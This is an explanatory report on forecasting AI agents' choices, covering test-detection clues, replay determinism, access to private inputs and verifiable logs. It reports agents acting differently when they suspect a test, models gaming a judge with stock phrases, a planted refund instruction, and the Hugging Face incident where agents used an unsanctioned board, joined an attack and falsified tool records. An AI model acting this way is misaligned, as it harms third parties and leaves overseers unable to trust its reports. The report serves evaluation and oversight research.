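For example, suppose the agent accepts $90 in 95 per cent of runs when it believes the situation is real, and in 60 per cent when it suspects a test. If 25 per cent of copies are suspicious, the copies overall accept in 86.25 per cent of runs. If 5 per cent of real agents are suspicious, the real agents overall accept in 93.25 per cent. The forecast is 7 percentage points too low, and running the copy more often won't correct it.

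The error comes from the difference in suspicion between the copy and the real agent. If the seller's real offer is so strange that any agent would suspect a test, the copy should read the same offer. Making the offer look more ordinary would leave the copy less suspicious than the real agent and make the prediction worse.

It therefore helps to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. Clues in the task include an offer that seems designed to tempt the agent, or an unusually tidy and complete request. The seller can reproduce the offer word for word because it writes the real one. Clues in the environment come from files, tool replies and other parties, most of which the seller has had to imitate.

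The methods described above could leave several clues of the second kind. *Trace2Eval* replaces some irrelevant files with empty ones. *MCP-Persona* replaces sensitive details such as phone numbers with fake ones, and its documentation-only simulators returned generic error messages instead of the real application's codes. When the Qwen researchers trained their models with a judge, the models learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" because the judge rewarded them, and the researchers took several steps to stop this. They had also removed recorded web, phone and desktop sessions with failures such as HTTP errors and CAPTCHA challenges (tests meant to keep out automated visitors), so a model trained on the rest may simulate pages that load too reliably.

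An experiment can measure the two kinds of clue separately by combining a real and an invented task with a real and an imitated environment. With made-up numbers, the share of agents that suspect a test might be:

| | Real environment | Imitated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Real offer | 5% | 25% |
| Invented offer | 30% | 45% |

Here the seller needs to know the effect of the imitated environment when the offer is real, which is to raise suspicion by 20 points. An experimenter who changed the offer and the environment together would see a rise of 40 points, from 5 to 45 per cent, and couldn't tell how much improving the tool replies would help. The seller couldn't fill in the left-hand column without the buyer's cooperation, but the buyer or the model's developer could. OpenAI's researchers, for instance, have tested both a tool simulator and whether models can tell simulated use from real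 use.

Suspicion is hard to measure even with that access. Asking the agent whether it thinks this is a test may put the idea into its context, so the question should come after the agent has made its choice. The agent may mention a suspicion unprompted in its written reasoning, but it could also be suspicious without writing so. A more direct check is to remove one clue at a time, for instance by replacing empty files with realistic ones, and see whether the agent's choices change. If they do, the simulator needs to get that detail right, even if the agent never mentions it.

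## Repeating a run when every input is on record

Suppose the buyer gives the seller its agent's system prompt, its memory, every tool result and a copy of its files. The seller already has the weights. The sum over possible private inputs then has only one term, so any remaining error must come from running the model. A second run can differ from the first even at temperature zero.

### What a sufficient record contains

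*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a protocol called DFAH for repeating the runs of agents that investigate financial alerts. For each rerun, it specifies the case, the model and where it runs, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser that turns the model's text into an action, the stopping rule and the state of the environment. It also specifies the sampling settings, both as requested and as sent. In the paper's experiments, the logs for Anthropic's models showed a temperature of zero, but the requests had omitted the setting, so the models ran at the provider's default.

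A record must also include the events of the run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier point and try again. The system writes one entry for every model call, with the full messages, settings, tool definitions and response, and one for every tool call, with the arguments, result and any error. Each entry points to versions of the working files saved before and after the step, so the system can restore context and files to the same moment.

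In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) record runs of multi-agent systems. They store the task, the initial state, the configuration and all model and tool results. They also store the order of events and the dependencies between them, because two agents working in parallel could otherwise act in a different order when the run is repeated.

| What to record | What can differ without it |
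|---|---|
| Messages, tool definitions and settings for each model call | The copy reads another context or samples at another temperature |
| Parser and stopping rule | The same text leads to a different action, or the run ends early |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and errors | The copy sees today's price where the agent saw yesterday's |
| Files before and after each step | A query returns the state from the wrong moment |
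| Order of events | A colleague's message arrives after the decision it influenced |
| Hardware, software version and random seed | The same context gives slightly different probabilities or another draw |

*AgentRewind* restores only the agent's working files, so the effects of network requests and calls to outside services remain. Luan and colleagues point out that effects can also be missing, because returning a stored success message doesn't carry out the original action.

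### Live reruns and controlled replays

Khatchadourian distinguishes live reruns from controlled replays. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different result may come from the agent or from a change in the world. In a controlled replay, the experimenter supplies a frozen environment or recorded answers, plus a rule for calls that have no recorded answer. Luan and colleagues' rule is to stop the replay at the first call that doesn't match the record. This prevents false answers, but if the replay stops before the agent responds to the $90 offer, the seller has no prediction.

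Luan and colleagues' system and *AgentRewind* also return the model's recorded responses up to a chosen point. That part of the run matches the original because it is replayed, so the match is no evidence that the model would make the same choices again. The model makes new choices only from that point on. For the seller, the natural point is when the offer arrives, with everything before it restored from the record.

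Restoring the history helps reproduce a failure. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed runs of web-browsing systems, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. The same failure recurred in 68.0 per cent of attempts when they restarted the whole task, and in 80.8 per cent when they restored the history up to the failing step and continued live. The gain was 9.8 percentage points where the record supplied two or three events and 25.7 points where it supplied at least nine. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and a second check upheld 64 of the 72 judgements it covered.

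Some of the remaining differences came from the outside world. In one case, Wikipedia's server answered the original request normally but rejected the same request during the replay with a "too many requests" error.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

The sampler's random draw is the easiest source of variation to control. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain that fixing the state of the pseudo-random number generator makes a model's output reproducible if the weights, context, decoding method and numerical environment are also fixed. They add that a seed, which sets the generator's starting state, can't fix the hidden conditions inside a hosted service.

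At temperature zero, tokens are not drawn at random, but their scores can still change between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs enormous numbers of such additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that in fast graphics-processor programs the order depends on the shape of the computation, and that a difference in the last digits can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

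A shared server processes requests from different customers together in a batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server picks its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, partly by the number of tokens in the batch. The purchasing agent's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the buyer's own logs wouldn't normally show.

Xin and colleagues also note that a model groups its additions differently when it reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 at once. This could affect a replay on an idle machine, because the original agent generated its earlier messages one token at a time, while a simulator that pastes the finished transcript into a copy makes the model read them in one pass.

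These shifts are usually small. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the top token's probability varied with batch size. The standard deviation was about 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and less than 0.1 points in FP16, which keeps more digits. The chosen token changes only if the shift exceeds the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the variation is negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

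An agent that is almost certain to accept $90 will therefore probably accept it on any server. But suppose another agent's next token is "accept" with probability 50.1 per cent and "reject" with probability 49.9 per cent. Shifting 0.2 points from "accept" to "reject" reverses its answer at temperature zero, but lowers the chance of acceptance by only 0.2 points at temperature one.

Changes by the provider are harder to detect. The same model name in a provider's interface may not always refer to the same weights. Luan and colleagues requested "deepseek-v4-flash" throughout, but they can't confirm from their records which revision answered or even which company ran it. They don't measure how often such changes occur. The seller's downloaded weights stay fixed, but if the buyer rents the same open model from a hosting company, that company may change the version or the numerical precision without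 telling anyone.

### How often runs repeat at temperature zero

Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of server load. They gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of load, on servers with standard settings. The load changed the solution text for 790 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 with Llama-3.1-70B, but it changed the final answer for only 33 and 16 problems, respectively.

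Agents repeat themselves less reliably, because a small change in text can lead to another tool call and so to a different context.

| Source | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues | 656 combinations of task, model and recovery method, three runs each | All three runs succeeded or all three failed in 74.7% |
| Luan and colleagues | 54 successful runs, three reruns each | 77 of 162 reruns succeeded again (47.5%) |
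| Khatchadourian | Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 financial alerts, three runs each | Same decision in every run for 68% of alerts |
| Khatchadourian | Qwen 2.5 7B on the same alerts, run locally, eight runs each | Same decision in every run for 100% of alerts |

Luan and colleagues' figure probably exaggerates how unstable a typical run is. Only 64 of their 600 original runs succeeded, so many of the successes may have been lucky, and lucky runs tend not to repeat. Zhuang and colleagues' figure includes runs in which a separate model blocked some of the agent's actions, and agreement in those runs fell as low as 48.8 per cent. Agreement also depends on how many runs are compared. Khatchadourian calculates that an agent that makes one choice 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent will make the same choice throughout 73 per cent of sets of three runs but only 43 per cent of sets of eight.

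For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on a set of 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B's success rate in one harness still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent across ten passes through the tasks. Setting the temperature to zero didn't reduce the variation between passes for any agent they tested.

Setting the temperature to zero can change the behaviour that a simulator is trying to predict. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4 per cent of tasks at temperature one and 20.4 per cent at temperature zero in the same harness.

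### Exact replay and its cost

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats the model call as the one input that software can't reliably recompute. The system records each response and, for replays, reports how often the model chooses the recorded action again (the action-match rate). Shah gives no value of this rate for hosted models, but observes that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly when it handles one request at a time, which means no other requests share its batch.

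Khatchadourian's results suggest that a seller should test whether runs repeat on its own machine. The local models in that study ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, yet GPT-OSS 20B repeated its decision in all eight runs for only 86 per cent of the financial alerts. Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 100 per cent of the alerts but 94 per cent of a second set of tasks about faulty data. The records don't show the cause. The software may have reused stored calculations from earlier requests, which Xin and colleagues found can alter the rounding.

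On shared servers, engineers can remove the effect of other requests by making the model batch-invariant. *CoRun* (2026) defines this as giving a request the same output regardless of its position in the batch or what else the batch contains. The usual method restricts the server to kernels that always add numbers in the same order, which is slow. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding one request that needed deterministic output to ten ordinary ones cut the server's total output by 56 per cent, because the whole batch had to use the slower kernels.

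Newer methods slow the model much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant and adds 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to the running time. Xin and colleagues fix only the few values through which the batch influences the choice of kernel, and their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings. When they also fixed the seeds, all 512 test runs of each of three models were bit-for-bit identical at temperature one and in different batches.

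This guarantee holds only within one deployment, with the same model, software, hardware and fixed values. A seller with the right weights, context and seed could still get different text if it splits the model across two graphics processors and the buyer uses four.

### How mismatches add up over a long run

As with the 20-call log, the chance that a rerun is still following the record shrinks with every step. With a 99 per cent chance of a match at each of 100 steps,

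0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366

so only about 37 per cent of reruns follow the whole recorded path. Raising that to 90 per cent would require a match rate of about 99.9 per cent per step.

The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally risky, which they aren't. If 98 of the 100 steps are certain to match and the other two are toss-ups, the average match rate is still 99 per cent, but only 25 per cent of reruns match throughout. Differences between tasks, by contrast, raise the share of complete matches. If half the tasks always match and the other half match with probability 0.98 at each step, the average is again 99 per cent, but the share of complete matches is (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2, or 57 per cent. Once a rerun departs from the record, the copy has a different context, so further mismatches become more likely.

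*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured where repeated runs of the same task first differ. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at temperature one, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. Sixty per cent of first differences appeared in the first two steps. This is weak evidence that early steps are especially risky, because even the tasks rated hard needed only about three tool calls on average.

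### When the path differs but the choice doesn't

The seller wants to know whether the agent accepts $90, and the agent can reach the same answer by different paths. In Yagubyan's experiment, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 out of 1 for similarity between runs, while the arguments, such as search terms and dates, scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 per cent of the time. Differences in which tools the agent called, and in what order, were related to whether it completed the task correctly, but differences in the arguments had no clear relation to it.

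Khatchadourian compared the same runs at several levels of detail. Across all three runs of each faulty-data task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in 84 per cent of cases, used the same set of tools in 56 per cent, and used the same tools in the same order in 26 per cent. The 84 per cent may be slightly too high, because the software recorded a default decision whenever it couldn't find one in the model's answer.

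Runs that reach the same decision can also differ in ways that matter to someone else. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative price, but only one also called the tool that refers a case to a human. Conversely, GPT-OSS 20B made the same sequence of tool calls in every run for three of the financial alerts, but its decision varied between runs.

In the purchasing example, reruns can match the recorded choice much more often than they follow the recorded path. A buyer in case A accepts $90 in 95 per cent of runs, so two independent runs agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Suppose 36.6 per cent of reruns follow the recorded path and the rest behave like fresh runs. The final choice then matches the record in 0.366 + 0.634 × 0.905 = 94 per cent of reruns. For a buyer equally likely to accept or reject, it matches in 0.366 + 0.634 × 0.5 = 68 per cent.

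Shah's method can locate a run's point of commitment, the last step at which redrawing the model's action still changes the outcome. The method redraws the action at one step, lets the run continue, repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original one. In Shah's example, a customer-service agent reads a message containing a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and its point of commitment comes one step before it calls the refund tool. If the purchasing agent reaches that point when it reads a rival's quote, differences in its later steps will seldom affect its answer to the seller.

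### Probabilities and exact actions

Numerical variation changes individual outputs much more than it changes how often each result occurs. In Xin and colleagues' test, the load altered the text of 60 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions under standard settings, but the model's accuracy was 93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 per cent at the three loads. A seller with the full record can therefore estimate the chance of acceptance from repeated runs, as long as it uses the buyer's temperature and numerical precision, and an environment that responds to the copy as it would to the original agent.

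The seller needs more cooperation from the buyer to predict the exact action when the agent's answer is uncertain. The buyer would have to use a batch-invariant server or a machine that handles one request at a time, and reveal its hardware, software version and seed before the agent answers. The tools would also have to return the same results to the seller's simulation as to the buyer's agent. If the buyer keeps the seed secret and samples at temperature one, the seller can learn the odds of acceptance but not which answer will be sampled. Not knowing the answer matters strategically when the odds are close to even.

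## Who can obtain the private inputs

An exact rerun needs the agent's context, its environment and details of the server it ran on, and different parties usually hold these. In a purchase, for example, the buyer has the system prompt and stored notes, the buyer's hosting company has the server settings, and a rival supplier knows the price it is about to quote. How much a simulation can include therefore depends on who runs it.

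### Access by party

The developer that trained a model has its weights, but whether it has anything else depends on where the model runs. If the buyer runs an open model on its own machines, the developer receives nothing from the session. If the buyer calls the model on the developer's servers, every call sends the developer the whole context, which it could store unless its contract with the buyer forbids that. The developer still wouldn't have the files the agent didn't open.

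The company that deploys an agent has its own instructions, documents and databases, but often doesn't have the model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public information up to the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. When a business builds an agent on another company's platform, neither side can fully see what the other contributes, so the business may lack part of its own agent's system prompt.

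A counterparty such as the seller has the messages it sent, the replies it received and whatever is public. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that only two of nine leading AI companies publish system prompts. The seller may not know that it is dealing with an AI agent. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied, and six agents identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. A seller that doesn't know which model it is dealing with can't tell which weights to run.

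An outside investigator depends on what the developer or deployer agrees to share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI shared more than a thousand transcripts but not the main model involved. Without such cooperation, an investigator has to use substitutes, such as public chat data in place of private logs.

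In the table, the investigator column describes METR's case. Cells marked "inferred" follow from how agents work and have no direct source.

| Input | Model's developer | Deploying company | Another agent dealing with it | Outside investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes (inferred) | Staufer and colleagues: mostly no, because most agents use other companies' closed models | Only if the developer publishes them (inferred) | METR: not for the main model |
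| System prompt | Yes, if it hosts the model (inferred) | Staufer and colleagues: its own part, but not always the platform's | Future of Life Institute: two of nine developers publish theirs. The deployer's part: no (inferred) | METR: yes, the task instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Passages the model read, if it hosts the model (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Public ones only (inferred) | Passages that appear in the transcripts (inferred) |
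| Persistent memory | Notes the model read, if it hosts the model (inferred) | Yes, if its own application stores the notes; no, if they are in an encrypted summary (inferred) | No (inferred) | Notes that appear in the transcripts (inferred) |
| Tool results | Those returned to a model it hosts (inferred) | Staufer and colleagues: 10 of 30 agents provide detailed traces | Only the replies it sent itself (inferred) | METR: most of them, some falsified |
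| Environment state | Little (inferred) | Its own systems, but not outside services (inferred) | Its own systems (inferred) | METR: a copy of one message board, but no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure |

### What companies publish

Anthropic and xAI are the two companies that publish system prompts. The Future of Life Institute found none for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. When it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, xAI's published prompts were about six months old and may no longer have matched those in use.

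Even a current copy may be incomplete. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for its current models, and uses that version in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. These prompts are for Claude's own apps, and Anthropic's updates to them don't apply to the API other businesses use to build agents. A purchasing agent built with the API would run on the buyer's instructions, which aren't on Anthropic's pages.

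In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. He also asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a conversation-ending tool that its published prompt doesn't mention. The model gave detailed rules for the tool. According to its reply, they came from separate blocks that the software adds depending on which features are on, along with notes on memory, web search and file creation.

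A model can be wrong about its own context, so this is weak evidence for the exact contents of those blocks. But it fits with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Willison had also already noted that the published prompts leave out the model's tool descriptions. For an agent, those descriptions may matter as much as the core prompt, because they define what it can do.

Anthropic keeps dated versions of its prompts. Haiku 4.5, for example, had one from October 2025 and another from January 2026, so someone reconstructing a chat from December 2025 can use the October version. The Fable 5.1 prompt contains a placeholder for the current date and time, which a simulator would have to fill in.

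Some agent instructions can be read even when a company doesn't publish its chat prompts. Willison (2026) quotes the base instructions that OpenAI's Codex gives to GPT-5.5, which tell the model not to mention goblins, raccoons and other creatures unless clearly relevant. They would help someone simulate a standard Codex session, but they don't include anything the user's company has added.

### What surveys of agents found

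In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but little about safety and risk management. Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in the second edition. Of the 30 agents they examined, 23 were fully closed and seven had a public framework or harness. They found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact.

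Ten agents provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool calls. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many business agents, public documents didn't make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. A buyer that wanted to share its agent's tool results with the seller might therefore have no complete record of them.

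Information about the underlying models is limited too. In the 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points for basic information about their models. Among the six companies scored in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second in 2023 to last in 2025.

None of these figures measures how often the seller could obtain a buyer's inputs. Measuring that would require sampling real dealings between agents and checking what the other party could see in each. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and contacts with developers, and didn't test the agents. Their counts also give every product equal weight, regardless of how many users it has.

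### What companies must report

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is one voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, it asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its safety and security chapter. But the Institute found no public system prompts from three of these five companies, so signing evidently doesn't make a prompt public.

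The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The report must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, and the company must keep the related documents for at least five years. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. Under both state laws, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an authority within 24 hours.

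These duties would seldom help someone simulate an agent. They apply only after a serious incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and the information goes to authorities. A refused offer of $90 wouldn't trigger them, and they wouldn't entitle the seller to see the buyer's logs. A report on root causes can also omit much of the context needed to run the agent again.

### The Hugging Face investigation

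In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that should have been isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then investigated what the agents had done and why. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

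The investigators' two main records were a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers about how staff had assembled the data.

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much activity was missing from them, the investigators took random messages from the board and tried to trace the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

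OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and shared a much larger set of transcripts. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced each one, and estimated that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were still missing short stretches, partly because the agents' containers had been reset.

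The test worked because the board was a second record of the same events. If the buyer gave the seller a transcript, the seller could check it in a similar way by looking for the messages it remembers sending. That would reveal a missing offer, but not a missing note from the buyer's manager, which the seller never saw.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between.

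In a test that hid known times and estimated them from their neighbours, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger where an agent rarely saw the time. In a simulation, even an error of a few minutes can put events in the wrong order.

**Falsified tool records.** At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. They learned of the falsification only on their third visit, so when they had only the earlier, less complete data, they were also less able to judge how reliable it was.

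METR explains that the agents couldn't see any tool output that was missing from the transcript. A copy given a transcript with falsified results would therefore still read what the original agent read. But someone who rebuilt the environment by running the recorded commands could get the wrong files, because those commands weren't always the ones that had run.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore had most of the context but not the weights, the opposite of the seller's position.

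They couldn't remove one message from an agent's context and rerun the agent to see whether it would still have joined the attack. To explain why agents had joined, they had to rely largely on what the agents had written, which is useful evidence but can't show what an agent would have done with a different context.

In July, METR had called for broader access in investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR obtained the interviews and most of the relevant transcripts. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training.

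Privileged access gave the investigators many transcripts that ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misrepresented some of what it read.

### Why an owner might reveal its agent's context

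An owner may want others to predict its agent correctly. Suppose a buyer has set a firm limit of $80. If the seller knew this, it could plan to ask for $80 or less instead of $90, and the two might reach a deal. The buyer could tell the seller its limit, but a buyer with a limit of $200 would gain from making the same claim, so the seller needs evidence.

If buyers can prove what their agents' contexts contain, the seller can also learn from their silence. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of buyers have a limit below $90. If all of them reveal it, a silent buyer must have a limit of $90 or more, and the chance that its agent accepts $90 rises from 50.9 to 68.4 per cent. Buyers whose agents remember a past default might then reveal that memory, hoping the seller will offer a guarantee. The remaining silent buyers would all be in case A, where the agent accepts 95 per cent of the time, so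 the seller could predict their agents well without seeing any of their inputs.

This process, which economists call unravelling, stops early if some buyers have other reasons for silence. If half the buyers with low limits can't show their prompts, perhaps because of a confidentiality agreement, and buyers with bad memories stay silent too, the seller learns much less from silence. A silent buyer's agent then accepts $90 with probability 0.494 / 0.85, or 58 per cent.

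The buyer could mislead the seller with a genuine document, for example by showing a real system prompt with a limit of $80 and leaving out a later message that allows $100 for urgent parts. The seller needs to know that the context is genuine and complete, and that the agent will use it when the offer arrives.

### What signatures and hardware can prove

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a particular text and that nobody has altered the text since. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests. A website can use the signature to confirm where a request came from, but not to learn what the agent had read before sending it.

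To protect a whole log, the software can chain its entries together. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, which changes if the text changes. If *r*ₙ is the *n*-th record, its fingerprint also includes the one before it:

*F*ₙ = Hash(*F*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

If someone later edits or deletes record 12, the fingerprint of that record and every later one changes, so a signature on the latest fingerprint protects the entire log up to then. The buyer could still cut off the end of the log and present an earlier signed version, or keep two logs and show the more convenient one. It can make this harder by sending each new fingerprint to an independent party during the run.

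A signed log can still be wrong. If the buyer's software records a budget of $80 when the real figure is $200, the signed log will preserve the wrong figure. The log can also be wrong if an agent can interfere with the software that records its tool calls, as happened in the Hugging Face case. The part that signs the log therefore has to be outside the agent's control and receive each result directly from the tool. Even then, the log won't include a phone call in which the manager changed the limit.

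Hardware attestation can establish what software is running. Some processors can compute a program's fingerprint as it loads and sign that fingerprint with a secret key from the manufacturer. The seller compares it with the fingerprint of a program whose code it has inspected. If that program also signs the fingerprints of the weights, the context and the answer, the seller can confirm that this model produced this answer from this context.

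This is much stronger evidence than a copy of a prompt, but the seller still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the chip's protection. Attestation also can't prove that a tool's reply was true or that the buyer runs only one agent. The buyer could run ten agents with different limits and show the seller whichever one suits the buyer, unless the buyer first commits to letting a particular agent make the purchase. Even then, a person at the buyer's company could overrule that agent.

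Attestation could also let a buyer prove one fact without revealing the rest. A program that both sides have inspected could read the buyer's private system prompt on protected hardware and report only whether the limit is below $90. As calculated earlier, that answer would raise the seller's accuracy from 50.9 to 74.9 per cent. The program could also run the seller's simulation on the buyer's full context and return only the predicted chance of acceptance.

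The program would have to answer only a few questions about hypothetical prices, because the answers would soon reveal the limit it was meant to protect. If that limit is a whole number of dollars from $1 to $128, the seller can find it exactly with seven yes-or-no answers.

### Reasons to withhold inputs

**Privacy.** An agent's context may include customers' names, employees' messages and records of unrelated purchases. The owner can remove these before sharing a transcript, and most of them probably have no effect on the agent's answer to a price of $90. But the seller must then trust the owner's judgement about what was irrelevant. A program on protected hardware could avoid the need for that trust by processing the full transcript and outputting only the result.

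**Trade secrets.** System prompts and harness details may contain methods that a competitor could copy. OpenAI's agreement with METR was one compromise. The investigators read full transcripts in private, while OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report and limited it to thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR, unlike OpenAI, had no trade secrets of its own to protect.

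**Security.** A prompt that lists an agent's safeguards could help an attacker look for gaps, and files or tool results may contain passwords. The seller doesn't need the passwords, so the owner can replace them with placeholders. The case for hiding the safeguards is weaker. The Future of Life Institute argues that undisclosed prompts make it hard for outside experts to verify a company's safety claims. Attackers can also sometimes infer prompts from an agent's outputs, so safeguards that depend on secrecy may stop working.

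A buyer can weaken its bargaining position by disclosing its private inputs. If the seller learns that the buyer's limit is $200, it may raise its price above $90. Removing names or running the check on protected hardware doesn't help, because the seller can still work out what to charge from the prediction that the agent would accept $150. The buyer could demand a binding price before it reveals anything, but the seller would then have less use for the prediction. A buyer with a high limit will therefore usually prefer not to disclose it, even if the seller can infer something from its silence because other buyers disclose theirs.

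## How accurate predictions are with and without the private inputs

A seller that can't get the private inputs needs to know how much accuracy it loses. OpenAI's researchers have measured how well a developer can use its users' real conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Other researchers, without access to such data, have tried to predict agents' behaviour, mostly from what the agents did in the past.

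### Forecasts from real conversations

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they picked random user messages from conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply.

A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool had returned. The researchers used the share of replies showing each kind of misbehaviour as their forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would show it in real use. After the release, they graded GPT-5.4's real replies in the same way and compared the two rates.

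The new model therefore read contexts from real users, which is far more information than the seller could give its copy. But the researchers left out chats with file attachments, business accounts and Codex sessions, so the main results concern ordinary chat. They also simulated only one reply per conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns hadn't made the estimates meaningfully better.

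The method was compared with two simpler ones. Challenging Prompts tests each model on prompts that have provoked misbehaviour before. The other uses the previous model's rate of misbehaviour as the prediction for the new model.

Simulation was good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. In the nine categories where it can be compared with Challenging Prompts, rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases over three releases. Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92 per cent) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 per cent). Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the right direction for 84 per cent of changes this large.

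Part of the gap between 92 and 54 per cent comes from the extremism category, which accounts for three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts. The test prompts in that category drew no unsafe replies from any of the models, so the method predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation would be correct in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Simulation's lead also shrinks when small changes are counted, with 20 of 27 cases correct against 16 for Challenging Prompts.

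### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecast rates had a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

Williams and colleagues had publicly registered a stricter test, predicting that simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of faults. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the test didn't support their prediction.

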